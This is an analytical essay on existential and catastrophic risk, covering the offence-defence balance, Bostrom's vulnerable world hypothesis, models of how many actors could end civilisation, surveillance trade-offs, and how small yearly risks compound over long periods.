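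Missile attack seems to have the advantage over defence however much both sides spend. Suppose that each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of destroying a missile, and that every missile that survives hits its target. With one interceptor per missile, an average of two missiles in ten would get through, or twenty in a hundred. To keep the average below two against a hundred missiles, the defender would need three interceptors for each, or 300 in all. Defence could win if the interceptors formed a solid wall, but Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible, because so many interceptors would get in one another's way. They were considering attacks on a warship, which may survive a hit or two, whereas even one nuclear hit would be disastrous for a city.

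Defence is likely to win in the long run where defenders can cover every route of attack and covering a route makes it safe. These conditions could plausibly hold for software but clearly don't hold for cities under nuclear attack.

### Disease

Disease provides the strongest evidence that protection can grow faster than harm. Smallpox killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century, far more than the two world wars combined, and nobody has caught it naturally since 1977. Gabe and Shimi count its eradication among the achievements of technology.

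Vaccination can stop a disease without reaching everyone. If nobody were immune, each person with smallpox would infect roughly five others. Once more than four people in five are immune, each case causes fewer than one new case on average, and the outbreak dies out. In general, the share of people who must be immune is 1 − 1/R, where R is the average number each case would infect if nobody were immune. Vaccination can therefore work despite some gaps, whereas a single flaw in a piece of software can be enough for an attacker to break in.

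Sanitation can protect people even from a danger they misunderstand. London built its sewers in the 1860s largely because officials blamed cholera on foul air. They were wrong, but the sewers carried waste away from the drinking water. The city's last big cholera epidemic, in 1866, mainly struck a part of the East End that the new system didn't yet serve.

These victories were over natural diseases, which evolve without design, whereas people could engineer a virus to evade existing vaccines. Gabe and Shimi point out that within days of the publication of a new virus's genome, scientists can design a vaccine against it or engineer a more dangerous version. But a vaccine takes much longer to deliver than to design. The American company Moderna designed its covid vaccine within days of the genome's release in January 2020, but the public didn't get the first doses until December. A vaccine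 needs trials, factories and clinics, and people have to agree to take it, while a virus spreads by itself. This difference in delivery is a better reason to fear engineered disease than the argument from thermodynamics.

### Worst possible harm and expected harm

The worst possible harm can rise while expected harm falls. The worst possible harm is the most damage that people could do with the technology they have. Expected harm is the average harm across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

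Suppose a great war has a 1 in 20 chance of breaking out each year and would kill 20 million people. The expected toll is a million deaths a year. New weapons then raise the toll of a great war to two billion, but they frighten governments so much that the yearly chance of one drops to 1 in 4,000. The worst harm is now a hundred times greater, while the expected toll has halved to 500,000 deaths a year. But the chance of a war that kills at least 15 per cent of humanity, Bostrom's threshold, has risen from zero to 1 in 4,000 a year. In this example, the weapons save lives on average but make a global catastrophe possible.

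Brodie expected the atomic bomb to deter attacks, because even a certain victory isn't worth having if the attacker must expect atomic bombs in return. The retaliation doesn't have to be certain to deter. Until then the American military had existed chiefly to win wars, Brodie wrote, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them". He didn't think the bomb made war impossible, since the prospect of modern war should have been enough to prevent the Second World War and wasn't. He also assumed that the victim would know who had attacked, which was reasonable when there were two or three great powers. It is less reasonable for a virus that someone releases in secret, or as more people gain the means to do great harm.

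*Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (Van Evera, 1998) argues that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. Nuclear weapons make it easy to destroy a country but very hard to conquer one that has them, so the risk of war can be low even when destruction is easy. This is a good reason to accept the warning in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* that deaths in conflict don't measure the offence-defence balance.

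Expected harm may not rise steadily as attack becomes easier. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* uses a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they need large arsenals to deter each other and any war between them is large. When attack has a very great advantage, war is likely but tends to be quick and less destructive. That last result is no reassurance about nuclear weapons, since a nuclear war could destroy both countries in an afternoon.

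Protective technologies can also lower the expected harm while making the worst possible outcome worse. Smallpox killed about two million people in 1967. Vaccines have since eradicated it, so routine vaccination has stopped, and most people alive today have never been vaccinated against it. One laboratory in the United States and one in Russia still keep the virus. If it escaped, far fewer people would be immune than in 1967, although several governments stockpile vaccine.

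### Favouring defence

Because the balance differs from one technology to another, people could try to speed up the protective ones, as the Effective Altruism Forum critic of von Neumann's essay hoped. In the software example, an attacker who finds two of the ten flaws has 1.6 usable ones on average if the defender has also found two, but only 0.4 if the defender had the tool first and has already found eight. A head start can take defenders past the dangerous middle of the table before attackers get there.

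The safest technologies to favour are those that are hard to use for attack. Sewers, better ventilation and grain stores are good candidates, although grain stores can also feed an invading army. These technologies also protect against many dangers, and building them in advance avoids the kind of delay that held up the covid vaccines.

But many technologies can increase both harm and protection. Developers can search software for flaws to repair, and attackers can use the same search to find flaws to exploit. Researchers who study how a virus might become more dangerous, so that they can prepare a vaccine, may also learn how to make it more dangerous. Giving defenders the results first helps only if they can act on them before the knowledge spreads.

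Some purely protective devices are also dangerous, because they can make war more likely. If one nuclear power could reliably shoot down its rival's missiles, it would no longer have to fear retaliation, and Brodie's reason for expecting peace would disappear. Even an imperfect shield might seem good enough to a government that planned to strike first and then face only the few missiles its rival had left. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit such defences in 1972 partly for this reason. A missile shield could thus reduce deaths in a nuclear war and still increase the expected harm.

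Perhaps nobody needs to plan protection, because people buy more of it as threats grow. *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* compares fears of a severe imbalance between offence and defence to "peak oil" predictions that an oil shortage would bring down civilisation. Oil became expensive, but high prices encouraged people to find more and use less. In the same way, costly attacks should encourage spending on defence.

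The American navy's experience supports this view but also shows its weakness. According to Brodie, the ships at Pearl Harbor in 1941 were "virtually naked" against aircraft, because admirals who denied that aeroplanes seriously threatened battleships had not fitted enough of the best guns available. Two years later, by the navy's estimate, the close-range anti-aircraft defences of its older battleships were a hundred times as effective. Protection improved very fast once the navy took the threat seriously, but that happened only after it lost much of a fleet, a loss the United States could survive and replace.

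## What changes when many people can do great harm

In 1941 only a few great powers could have built a fleet like the one that attacked Pearl Harbor, so the United States knew which countries to watch. If thousands of small groups could do as much damage, the danger would be greater even if no weapon became stronger. Suppose ten laboratories can make a deadly virus, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of releasing it in a given year, by accident or on purpose. The chance that at least one of them releases it that year is about 1 in 1,000. If cheaper equipment allows a thousand laboratories to make the same virus, the chance is nearly 1 in 10.

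More people also means more honest mistakes. Suppose a hundred well-meaning scientists each work out how to make the virus spread faster, and publishing the method would be a disaster. If each has a 95 per cent chance of realising this, the chance that all hundred keep quiet is about 1 in 170. Bostrom calls this the unilateralist's curse.

### A model with two numbers

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, models wider access with two numbers. E is the number of actors (people, groups or governments) who could end civilisation, and P is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. Civilisation ends the first time anybody acts. The chance that it survives for y years is

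(1 − P)^(E × y)

so the yearly risk is 1 − (1 − P)^E. The median survival time, by which civilisation is as likely as not to have ended, is about 0.7/(E × P) years. The table shows what happens if P is 1 in 10 million.

| Actors (E) | Yearly risk | Median survival |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 5 million | 3.5 million years |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 7,000 years |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 700 years |
| 180,000 | 1.8% | 40 years |
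| 1,000,000 | 9.5% | 7 years |

Sotos puts E at about 2 today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. This may be too low even for nuclear weapons. Bostrom cites evidence that for much of the Cold War, American officers several ranks below the president had the authority to launch them, and that still more officers had the physical ability to do so.

For biology, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of medical research, and found that about 1.5 million people had written papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. About 180,000 of them had written five or more. Sotos doesn't think these people could end civilisation now, but fears that a few discoveries could quickly give many of them the means to do so.

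Nobody knows what P is. Airline pilots are a rough comparison because each could kill hundreds of people and airlines screen them carefully. Investigators have blamed about five airliner crashes since 1990 on pilots deliberately crashing the plane, although some governments dispute the findings. With roughly 250,000 working pilots at any time, that is about one pilot in 2 million each year, or five times the rate in the table. But a pilot who wants to die may not want to end civilisation, and crashing a plane takes far less work than making a virus.

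Sotos offers the model as a reason why astronomers have found no other civilisations. Perhaps every civilisation learns to engineer living things before it settles other planets, and then somebody destroys it. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) uses the lack of detections to estimate how long civilisations last. On optimistic assumptions about how often intelligent life arises, it puts the typical lifespan of a technological civilisation at no more than about 5,000 years, because if they lasted longer we should expect to have found others. With P at 1 in 10 million, just 2,000 actors would produce an average lifespan of 5,000 years. But the lack of detections is weak evidence that technology destroys civilisations, because we would also expect to find none if intelligent life hardly ever arises.

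### Testing the assumptions

The model treats actors as independent, but people copy one another, and the same war or slump can push many of them towards violence at once. If one act is enough to end civilisation, this clustering lowers the yearly risk, because it leaves more years without any attacks. If the million actors always acted together or not at all, the yearly risk would be 1 in 10 million instead of 9.5 per cent.

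If the world could survive any one attack but not several together, the main danger would be attacks clustered in time, and no single attack would be decisive. *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe* (Shovelain and Turchin, 2018) raises the possibility that many people might, at about the same time, release viruses that would not be catastrophic individually.

The assumption that P is constant matters even more. An average of 1 in 10 million could describe two different populations. In one, everybody has the same chance each year of deciding to cause a catastrophe. In the other, one person in 10 million is determined to cause one as soon as possible, and the rest never would. If a million people chosen at random gain the means, the risk in the first year is 9.5 per cent either way.

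If anyone might turn dangerous, the annual risk after a year without a catastrophe is still 9.5 per cent, and a catastrophe within a century is almost certain. But if only a determined few are dangerous, a year without a catastrophe shows that the million includes none of them, so any further risk comes from newcomers. If new people replace the whole group three times in a century, four million people pass through it, and the chance of catastrophe over the century is about one in three. Letting P vary around its average greatly lengthens a civilisation's life in this second case, although Sotos claims that such variation can only shorten it. Screening newcomers would also do much more good here, because there would be specific dangerous people to find.

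E is unlikely to stay constant either. Shovelain and Turchin object that technology gets cheaper, so the number of actors should grow exponentially. They suppose this number doubles about every two years, and conclude that the risk of catastrophe would go from negligible to overwhelming within a "dangerous decade". Their paper is an unfinished draft with mistakes in its equations, including one equation that uses the latest number of actors for every earlier year. But the main result still holds when these mistakes are corrected. If the number of actors doubles steadily and P is small, the chance that a catastrophe has happened rises from 5 to 95 per cent in about six doublings, or twelve years at their rate. Making every actor a tenth as dangerous would delay this by less than seven years.

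The two-year doubling is the doubtful part. Shovelain and Turchin base it on the falling cost of computing and of reading DNA, but reading a genome cheaply doesn't give anyone the skill to build a virus and spread it. If the number of capable people doubled every 25 years, the dangerous period would last a century and a half rather than a decade, leaving much more time to respond.

Sotos allows for defence by counting only the actors who could get past it, and we can treat policing in a similar way. If the police stop 99 attempts in every 100, a million actors pose the same risk as 10,000 would without police, and the yearly risk falls from 9.5 to 0.1 per cent. But if the number of actors doubled every two years, the risk would return to 9.5 per cent in about thirteen years. However, the model leaves out near misses. A failed attempt to end civilisation would surely lead governments to spend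 far more on stopping the next one, just as Pearl Harbor led to more spending on the navy's guns.

### Curves of individual power

*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) presents the same worry as a graph. One curve shows how much good an ordinary person or small group can do, and another how much harm. Both rise as people understand the world better, because the same understanding can be used for either. A horizontal line marks where an individual could cause a catastrophe.

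To cross this line, somebody would have to discover what Nielsen calls a recipe for ruin, a simple, cheap set of instructions that people with typical education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage. Its discovery would raise E from a handful to millions. But the risk would start rising well before that, because the graph covers only ordinary people, and the most capable specialists would cross the line before them.

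Nielsen thinks people will probably find such a recipe one day, but admits that this is largely an intuition, which physicists and chemists share more often than economists do. The atomic bomb gives it some support. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, insisted "as an expert in explosives" that the bomb would never go off. Someone who knew nothing of nuclear physics had little reason to think that bringing two lumps of metal together could destroy a city.

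Nielsen expects artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, to abruptly change existing trends by speeding up discovery. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the power such a system would confer is a more basic danger than loss of control, which is many people's main worry, since an obedient system could also help someone make a weapon.

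The obvious objection is that individuals have gained a great deal of power over the past four centuries while everyday life has become much safer. Nielsen acknowledges this with a second graph, in which a person's effective ability to do harm stays roughly flat because laws, customs and institutions supply more safety. People can also have a technique without being able to use it well. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists, yet its attempt to spread anthrax in 1993 hurt nobody, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed just over a dozen people. Both facts are reassuring about the harm people can do now, but much less so about a recipe that needs no such skill.

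### The urn of inventions

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed blessings or do moderate harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because people can't un-invent things. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, and Bostrom thinks only luck has kept us from drawing one so far.

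The words "by default" refer to what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition, which has three features:

- States can't watch people closely enough to prevent nearly every serious crime, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- There is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

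The hypothesis is that technology will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves this condition. Bostrom distinguishes four ways this could happen.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few people with extreme motives devastate the world | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain strong reasons to do something devastating | Nuclear forces that a first strike could wipe out |
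| 2b | A great many people gain by doing slight harm, and the harm adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real thing |
| 0 | A technology that seems worth using devastates the world by accident | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into strange matter |

The apocalyptic residual matters mainly for weapons that anyone can make, and Bostrom estimates that halving it would cut the risk from such weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent. We don't know whether the next such weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so the number of attackers needed could be anything from one to thousands. Halving the number of willing attackers prevents a catastrophe only if the full number would have been enough and the remaining half are not. In Sotos's model, where one attacker is always enough, halving E nearly halves the yearly risk, but this only doubles the expected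 time until a catastrophe.

In the simplest version of the urn model, one draw is fatal and all the earlier ones may have been harmless, whereas in the pendulum model no single invention is fatal and each widens the swing a little. If black balls are equally common throughout the urn, the thousandth invention is no more dangerous than the first, and the yearly risk rises only if people draw faster. Stopping a single discovery is also more worthwhile in the urn model, because keeping a black ball in the urn could save the world, while banning one of the many inventions that widen the pendulum's swing would make little difference.

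Bostrom admits that the urn is a crude metaphor and suggests refining it so that many hands reach in at once, elastic bands tie some of the balls together, and a ball's texture may give a clue to its colour. Inventing a protection can also close a vulnerability. Shovelain and Turchin mention David Manheim's further suggestion that an accumulation of grey balls could be enough to cause an existential catastrophe. With that change, no single draw has to be decisive, which makes the urn model much more like the pendulum model.

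### Harm that nobody in particular does

Type 2b is the clearest example of a catastrophe with no decisive act. Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, with the world heading for 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about three. Nobody would have to want this outcome, or even be unusually selfish. Billions of people would drive, farm and heat their homes, and any one of them could stop without making a noticeable difference.

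When weapons are easy to make, each additional person with access to them makes it more likely that somebody will do something terrible. Each additional polluter instead adds a little to the damage from emissions, and the total is predictable because individual differences average out. A world with a million potential attackers may therefore avoid such an attack for decades by luck, but luck won't prevent the damage from billions of polluters.

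In another of Bostrom's examples, almost everyone can save a certain share of their yearly income by doing something that devastates civilisation if half the world's people do it. Judging by how little most people give to global charities, Bostrom guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent would tempt that many. Persuading people to refuse any saving below 2 per cent would prevent the catastrophe only if the saving were between 1 and 2 per cent. Bostrom concedes that charitable giving may be a poor guide, because people may sacrifice more to avoid causing harm than to do good.

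Each person's contribution is also larger than the word "slight" suggests. If four billion people together cause 1.2 billion deaths, enough to meet Bostrom's threshold, the average share is about a third of a death. One per cent of the average world income, about $13,000 a year, is $130. Few people would knowingly do that much harm for $130 if they could see the victim. They do it because the harm is spread across strangers, and because each person's choice almost certainly changes nothing that anyone could detect.

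Preventing this kind of danger takes less surveillance than stopping one person from releasing a virus. Dangerous emissions take years to build up, so governments can fine polluters afterwards, and it doesn't matter much if a few go unpunished. Getting governments to agree is harder, since each would like the others to bear the cost. They did agree to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 has largely succeeded. But a small number of companies made most of those chemicals, and substitutes were available. Almost the whole economy depends on fossil fuels, and governments have found it much harder to give them up.

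Slow damage gives people time to act only if they can foresee it. Bostrom describes a scenario in which greenhouse gases build up for years with little visible effect, and then temperatures rise sharply. By the time voters demanded action, most of the harmful emissions would already be in the air.

### Losing the middle ground

Governments could respond to these dangers by tightening control, or they could lose control altogether. *The Buckling World Hypothesis* treats these as the only two stable outcomes once technology passes a certain point, and compares the change to a ruler bending under too much force.

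The essay argues that at a modest level of technology, the middle ground between tyranny and collapse is stable. A government that drifts towards tyranny can't watch everyone, so it fails to foresee the revolt its rule provokes. Its citizens lack the means to bring the state down easily. Beyond the threshold, individuals can threaten the state on a scale it can't ignore. The state may respond with surveillance so thorough that resistance becomes hopeless, or it may collapse and leave behind too many dangerous weapons for anyone to restore order. The essay's real-world example is the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which included mass surveillance. That response shows a push towards control, but the United States did not become an absolute tyranny.

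When a reader doubted that a plastic ruler could teach us anything about politics, the essay's author replied that the ruler was an informal introduction to a pitchfork bifurcation. This is a change in which one stable state splits into two, and its standard equation is

dx/dt = rx − x³

Here x is the state's power measured from the moderate middle, with positive values leaning towards tyranny and negative values towards anarchy, and r is how far technology has passed the threshold. When r is negative, x returns to zero after a small disturbance, but when r is positive, the disturbance grows until x settles at √r or −√r.

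The equation implies a milder outcome than the essay describes. At r = 0.01, the new stable states are at 0.1 and −0.1, close to the old middle, and at r = 1 they are ten times as far out. A society just past the threshold would therefore become a little too repressive or a little too disorderly, and it could return to the middle if r fell again. It would reach absolute tyranny or absolute anarchy only if technology went far beyond the threshold, unless the real instability is more abrupt than the one in the equation.

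There would also be some warning, because a society would recover more slowly from small disturbances as it neared the threshold. Below the threshold, recovery time is proportional to 1/|r|, so recovery takes ten times as long at r = −0.1 as at r = −1. If countries began to take much longer to return to normal after a crisis, that would be some evidence for the model. So far, no measurements support the model, and no one has shown that real politics follows this equation.

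### Tabarrok's objections

Bostrom's general remedy is to leave the semi-anarchic default condition through extremely effective policing and strong global governance. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI checks the recordings, and officers step in if someone seems to be preparing an attack. Bostrom suggests a cost of $140 per person per year, which comes to a little over a trillion dollars a year worldwide. The system might have to be in place before a dangerous discovery is made, because the discovery could give only days or hours of warning.

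In *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, Tabarrok (2022) argues that faster technological progress would be safer than this. Dangerous technologies usually have antidotes. For example, vaccines, better masks or stronger immune systems could all protect against an engineered virus. If the urn holds an antidote for every black ball, it helps to draw many balls at once. Suppose ten inventions remain, including one danger and its antidote, and they arrive in random order. If they arrive one at a time, the danger comes before its antidote half the time. If they arrive in two batches of five, the danger arrives a batch before its antidote only 28 per cent of the time.

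A commenter on the essay objected that discovering an antidote isn't the same as having it ready everywhere. The covid vaccines showed how long that can take. Tabarrok replied that an antidote should mean something cheap and powerful enough to counter the danger if both appear at the same time. Defining the word this way answers the objection, but it leaves open whether every danger has such an antidote.

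Tabarrok also argues that faster progress shortens the wait between a danger and its remedy. Suppose the wait is ten years and distribution takes another five, so the world is exposed for fifteen. If research becomes ten times as fast but distribution still takes five years, each exposure lasts six years. The total exposure to all the dangers in the urn falls by 60 per cent. But dangers also arrive ten times as often, so the world faces four times as many at any one time. Going faster is therefore worthwhile only if the urn eventually runs out of dangers, as Tabarrok assumes, and if institutions can cope with several at once.

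The other objection is that a global surveillance state would itself be a catastrophic risk. States, rather than lone fanatics, have done most of the worst killing in history. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of the world's people, and the Khmer Rouge killed about a fifth of Cambodia's. Tabarrok expects a world government to crush dissent and hold back any technology that threatened its power, while seeking destructive weapons for itself. It might also fail at its job, since governments often worsen simpler problems they could easily solve, for instance by subsidising fossil fuels. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, also warns against relying too much on governance and doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable.

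Several commenters thought that Tabarrok had misread Bostrom. In the original paper, Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and offers it only as one reason for stronger surveillance, to be weighed against others. He also acknowledges the danger of despotism. This defence seems right, but it doesn't answer Tabarrok's main point, which is that surveillance may be a bad way to reduce catastrophic risk even if reducing that risk is all that matters. One commenter suggested that the world might need unusually strong controls only temporarily. Tabarrok replied that this requires a reliable way to take the powers back, and that nobody has designed one.

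Sotos's model gives a rough way to weigh the two risks. A perfectly effective world government would replace many dangerous actors with one. If a million people could each end civilisation, with P at 1 in 10 million, such a government would reduce the risk as long as its own chance of causing a catastrophe was below 9.5 per cent a year. If only a thousand people could do it, the government's chance would have to be below 1 in 10,000 a year, and we could not be assured of that from the history of governments. In that case it would be better to start with narrower measures, such as background checks on people who work with dangerous pathogens. Bostrom recommends these as a first step, and Tabarrok accepts that modest international policing of dangerous technologies could help.

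## How small yearly risks add up

A 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each year is easy to ignore. Anyone who lives to 80 under that risk has a 99 per cent chance of never seeing the catastrophe. But most people hope civilisation will last much longer than 80 years, and over 10,000 years the same yearly risk leaves it only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding the catastrophe.

### Multiplying the chances

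To get through two years, a civilisation has to survive the first and then the second, so we multiply the two chances. If r₁ is the hazard rate in the first year, r₂ the rate in the second, and so on, the chance of surviving n years is

S(n) = (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₙ)

If the hazard rate r is the same every year, the probability of surviving n years is (1 − r)ⁿ. Multiplying the yearly survival probabilities is correct even if the years aren't independent, because each year's hazard rate assumes survival up to that year and so already includes any influence of earlier years.

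Even modest rates can produce alarming figures within a lifetime. Marginal Revolution's *What is the Probability of a Nuclear War?* (2019) took an estimate of 1.17 per cent a year, which a researcher named Rodriguez had drawn from historical evidence, experts' views and forecasts, and compounded it over people's lives. Over 80 years, the chance of a nuclear war comes to 61 per cent. The post called such lifetime figures not crazy, "just crazy high". (Some nuclear wars would fall short of Bostrom's threshold, so the chance of a global catastrophe from this cause would be lower.)

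When the yearly risks are small, there is a good shortcut:

S(n) ≈ e^−(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)

The chance of survival depends almost entirely on the sum of the yearly risks. If they add up to 0.7, the chance is about 50 per cent. It falls to 37 per cent if they add up to 1, and to 5 per cent if they add up to 3. A century at 1 per cent a year is about as dangerous as a thousand years at 0.1 per cent, because both add up to 1.

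### Surviving for ever

A constant yearly risk of catastrophe makes catastrophe certain in the end. If the risk each year is r, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for n years is (1 − r)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero however small r is. But if the risk keeps falling, a civilisation may have a good chance of never suffering a catastrophe.

As long as no single year is certain to be fatal, the chance of surviving for ever is above zero if and only if the sum of all future yearly risks is finite.

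If r is the risk of catastrophe in a given year, given survival until then, the chance of surviving that year is 1 − r, which is never more than e^−r. The chance of surviving every year is the product of these yearly chances, so it is never more than e^−R, where R is the sum of the yearly risks. As R grows without limit, the chance of survival goes to zero.

If the yearly risks add up to a finite total, then after some year the remaining risks add up to less than one half. The chance that at least one of several disasters happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so a civilisation that reaches that year has a better than even chance of lasting for ever. It also has some chance of reaching that year, because it has to survive only a finite number of years first, and none of them is certain to be fatal.

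If the yearly risk of catastrophe falls towards zero too slowly, the chance of surviving for ever is still zero. Suppose the yearly risks are 1/100, 1/101, 1/102 and so on. The chance of surviving n years is then 99/(99 + n), which is a half after 99 years, 1 per cent after 9,801 years, and zero in the limit. If the risks are instead 1/10², 1/11², 1/12² and so on, they also start at 1 per cent but fall faster, and the chance of surviving for ever is 90 per cent.

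Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, calls a series of risks "survivable" if it leaves some chance of lasting for ever. The paper's example is data stored on hard drives that each have an even chance of failing in any year. The owner starts with one drive, adds another every year, and replaces any that fail. In year n the data is lost only if all n drives fail at once, which has a chance of 1 in 2ⁿ. Over all years these risks add up to 1, and the data has a 29 per cent chance of lasting for ever. If the owner stopped at ten drives, the risk would stay at about 1 in 1,000 a year and the data would eventually be lost. Adding drives for ever won't save the data either if every year also carries a constant chance of something that destroys them all, such as a giant comet hitting the planet.

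A constant yearly risk makes a catastrophe certain eventually, but how soon to expect one depends on the size of the risk. At 1 in a billion a year, a civilisation would have an even chance of lasting almost 700 million years, and by then the brightening sun would be a greater threat. Anyone who argues that catastrophe is inevitable because every year carries some risk still has to say how large the risk is.

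### Three paths

In the table, one civilisation has a constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year. Another starts at 0.01 per cent, but its risk doubles every 50 years. A third starts at 1 per cent, but its risk halves every 50 years.

| Chance of surviving | Constant 0.1% | 0.01%, doubling | 1%, halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 90% | 98% | 58% |
| 200 years | 82% | 90% | 51% |
| 300 years | 74% | 64% | 49% |
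| 400 years | 67% | 16% | 48% |
| 1,000 years | 37% | 0% | 48% |
| For ever | 0% | 0% | 48% |

The civilisation with the doubling risk has the shortest future, even though it looks by far the safest after a century. Its chance of survival falls from 64 per cent to 16 per cent between years 300 and 400, because that century carries about three times as much risk as the previous three combined. (The risk can't double for ever, as it would reach 100 per cent around year 660.) Stopping the growth in risk in year 300 wouldn't make this civilisation safe, because the risk would stay at 0.64 per cent a year, which gives an even chance of catastrophe within about 110 years.

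Slow growth in the number of people able to destroy a civilisation can also drastically shorten a long future. Sotos calculates that growth of 1 per cent a year would cut a civilisation's median survival time from 600 years to about 190. By the same calculation, a median of a million years would fall to about 920, although the number of dangerous people would have to keep growing until it was some ten thousand times as large.

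The civilisation with the halving risk has a 42 per cent chance of catastrophe in its first century and only about a 17 per cent chance in all the time after that. Eubanks measures such cases in "years at risk", the number of years the starting risk would have to last to add up to the same total risk as the whole endless series. Here that is about 73 years. If people could halve the risk every 25 years instead, the years at risk would fall to about 37, and the chance of surviving for ever would rise to 69 per cent.

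*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) examines a path on which the risk of extinction is high for several centuries and then drops to a low level. If the risk is 20 per cent a century, humanity has a 64 per cent chance of surviving two centuries, but only an 11 per cent chance of surviving ten. The later risk in this model is low but constant, so extinction is still certain eventually. At 0.01 per cent a century, though, humanity could expect to last about another million years, compared with only four more full centuries if the risk stayed at 20 per cent. Any estimate of how long humanity will last therefore depends a good deal on whether there is reason to expect a drop, and Thorstad thinks there probably won't be one.

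The assumption that the yearly risk stays constant also needs justification. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* objects to treating nuclear war like a repeated coin toss that must eventually come up the wrong way. The conditions that determine the odds are likely to change over a long enough period, and people's choices can improve them. This is a good objection to extending today's risk over 8,000 years, but conditions can also change for the worse.

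### When nobody knows the rate

So far we have assumed that we know the yearly risk. Suppose instead that it is constant but equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent. The chance of surviving 1,000 years is then 45 per cent. Averaging the two rates first, to about 0.5 per cent a year, would wrongly give a chance of only 0.6 per cent.

To find the overall chance of survival, we work out survival separately for each rate and then average the results. Almost no civilisation lasts 1,000 years at a risk of 1 per cent a year, while 90 per cent do at 0.01 per cent, so the average is about 45 per cent. Averaging the rates first gives far too low an answer because it applies part of the high rate's risk to later centuries, which high-risk civilisations hardly ever reach.

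The longer a civilisation survives, the more likely it is that its yearly risk of catastrophe is low. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.01 per cent or 1 per cent. A civilisation is 2.7 times as likely to survive a century at the lower risk, so if it does survive, the odds in favour of the lower risk rise from even to 2.7 to 1.

| Years survived | Chance of lasting this long | Chance that the rate is 1% | Risk in the next year |
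|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 68% | 27% | 0.28% |
| 300 | 51% | 5% | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | 45% | 0.005% | 0.01% |

The civilisation hasn't become any safer in the meantime. Its yearly risk was either 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent all along, and only its members' evidence about that risk has changed. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) compares this to a radioactive atom of an unknown kind. The longer it lasts without decaying, the longer we should expect it to last, though nothing about the atom has changed.

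Ord also calculates the chance of survival if the rate is equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum K. When Kt is large, the chance of surviving t years is approximately 1/(Kt). If K is 1 per cent a year, the chance is about 10 per cent for 1,000 years and 1 per cent for 10,000. The risk in the next year falls roughly as 1/t, so a civilisation that has survived 1,000 years has about an even chance of surviving another 1,000. The chance of survival still approaches zero, as it did with risks of 1/100, 1/101 and so on, but very slowly.

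This effect has limits. If the rate has a minimum, the estimated risk can't fall below it. In the example with two rates, that minimum is 0.01 per cent a year, and the chance of surviving 10,000 years is only 18 per cent. Ord finds that people can still expect a longer future the longer they survive if the rate grows as a power of time, such as its square or cube, but not if it grows exponentially. If the risk doubles every 50 years, starting at a hundredth of the feared level delays the danger by only about 330 years.

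Past survival is also evidence only about dangers that existed at the time. Eighty years without a nuclear war is strong evidence against a constant risk of 5 per cent a year, because the chance of avoiding war for that long would have been about 1 in 60. It is weak evidence against a constant risk of 1 per cent a year, since the chance would then have been 45 per cent. It is almost no evidence about the risk from a virus that nobody could have made until last year.

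Uncertainty about the yearly risk improves the odds of long-run survival only if the average stays the same. Often the average rises, because people start from a reassuringly low best guess and then have to allow for being wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how much this matters when an expert calculates that a risk is tiny. Its test case is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. Suppose a calculation puts some risk at 1 in a billion a year, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation is flawed and the true risk is 1 in 1,000 a year. The chance of catastrophe over 1,000 years then rises from 1 in a million to about 1 in 1,600, and almost all of that chance comes from the possible mistake.

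### When risks share a cause

Several readers of the Marginal Revolution post objected that the chances of nuclear war in different years aren't independent. The reply was that the total chance might then be larger. It might also be smaller. If the 1.17 per cent is the average of two equally likely rates, 2.3 per cent and 0.04 per cent, the chance of a war within 80 years is 44 per cent instead of 61 per cent. The total would be larger if governments grew careless and war became more likely the longer peace lasted. If war were equally likely to break out for the first time in each of the 80 years, with a chance of 1.17 per cent for each, the total would be 94 per cent.

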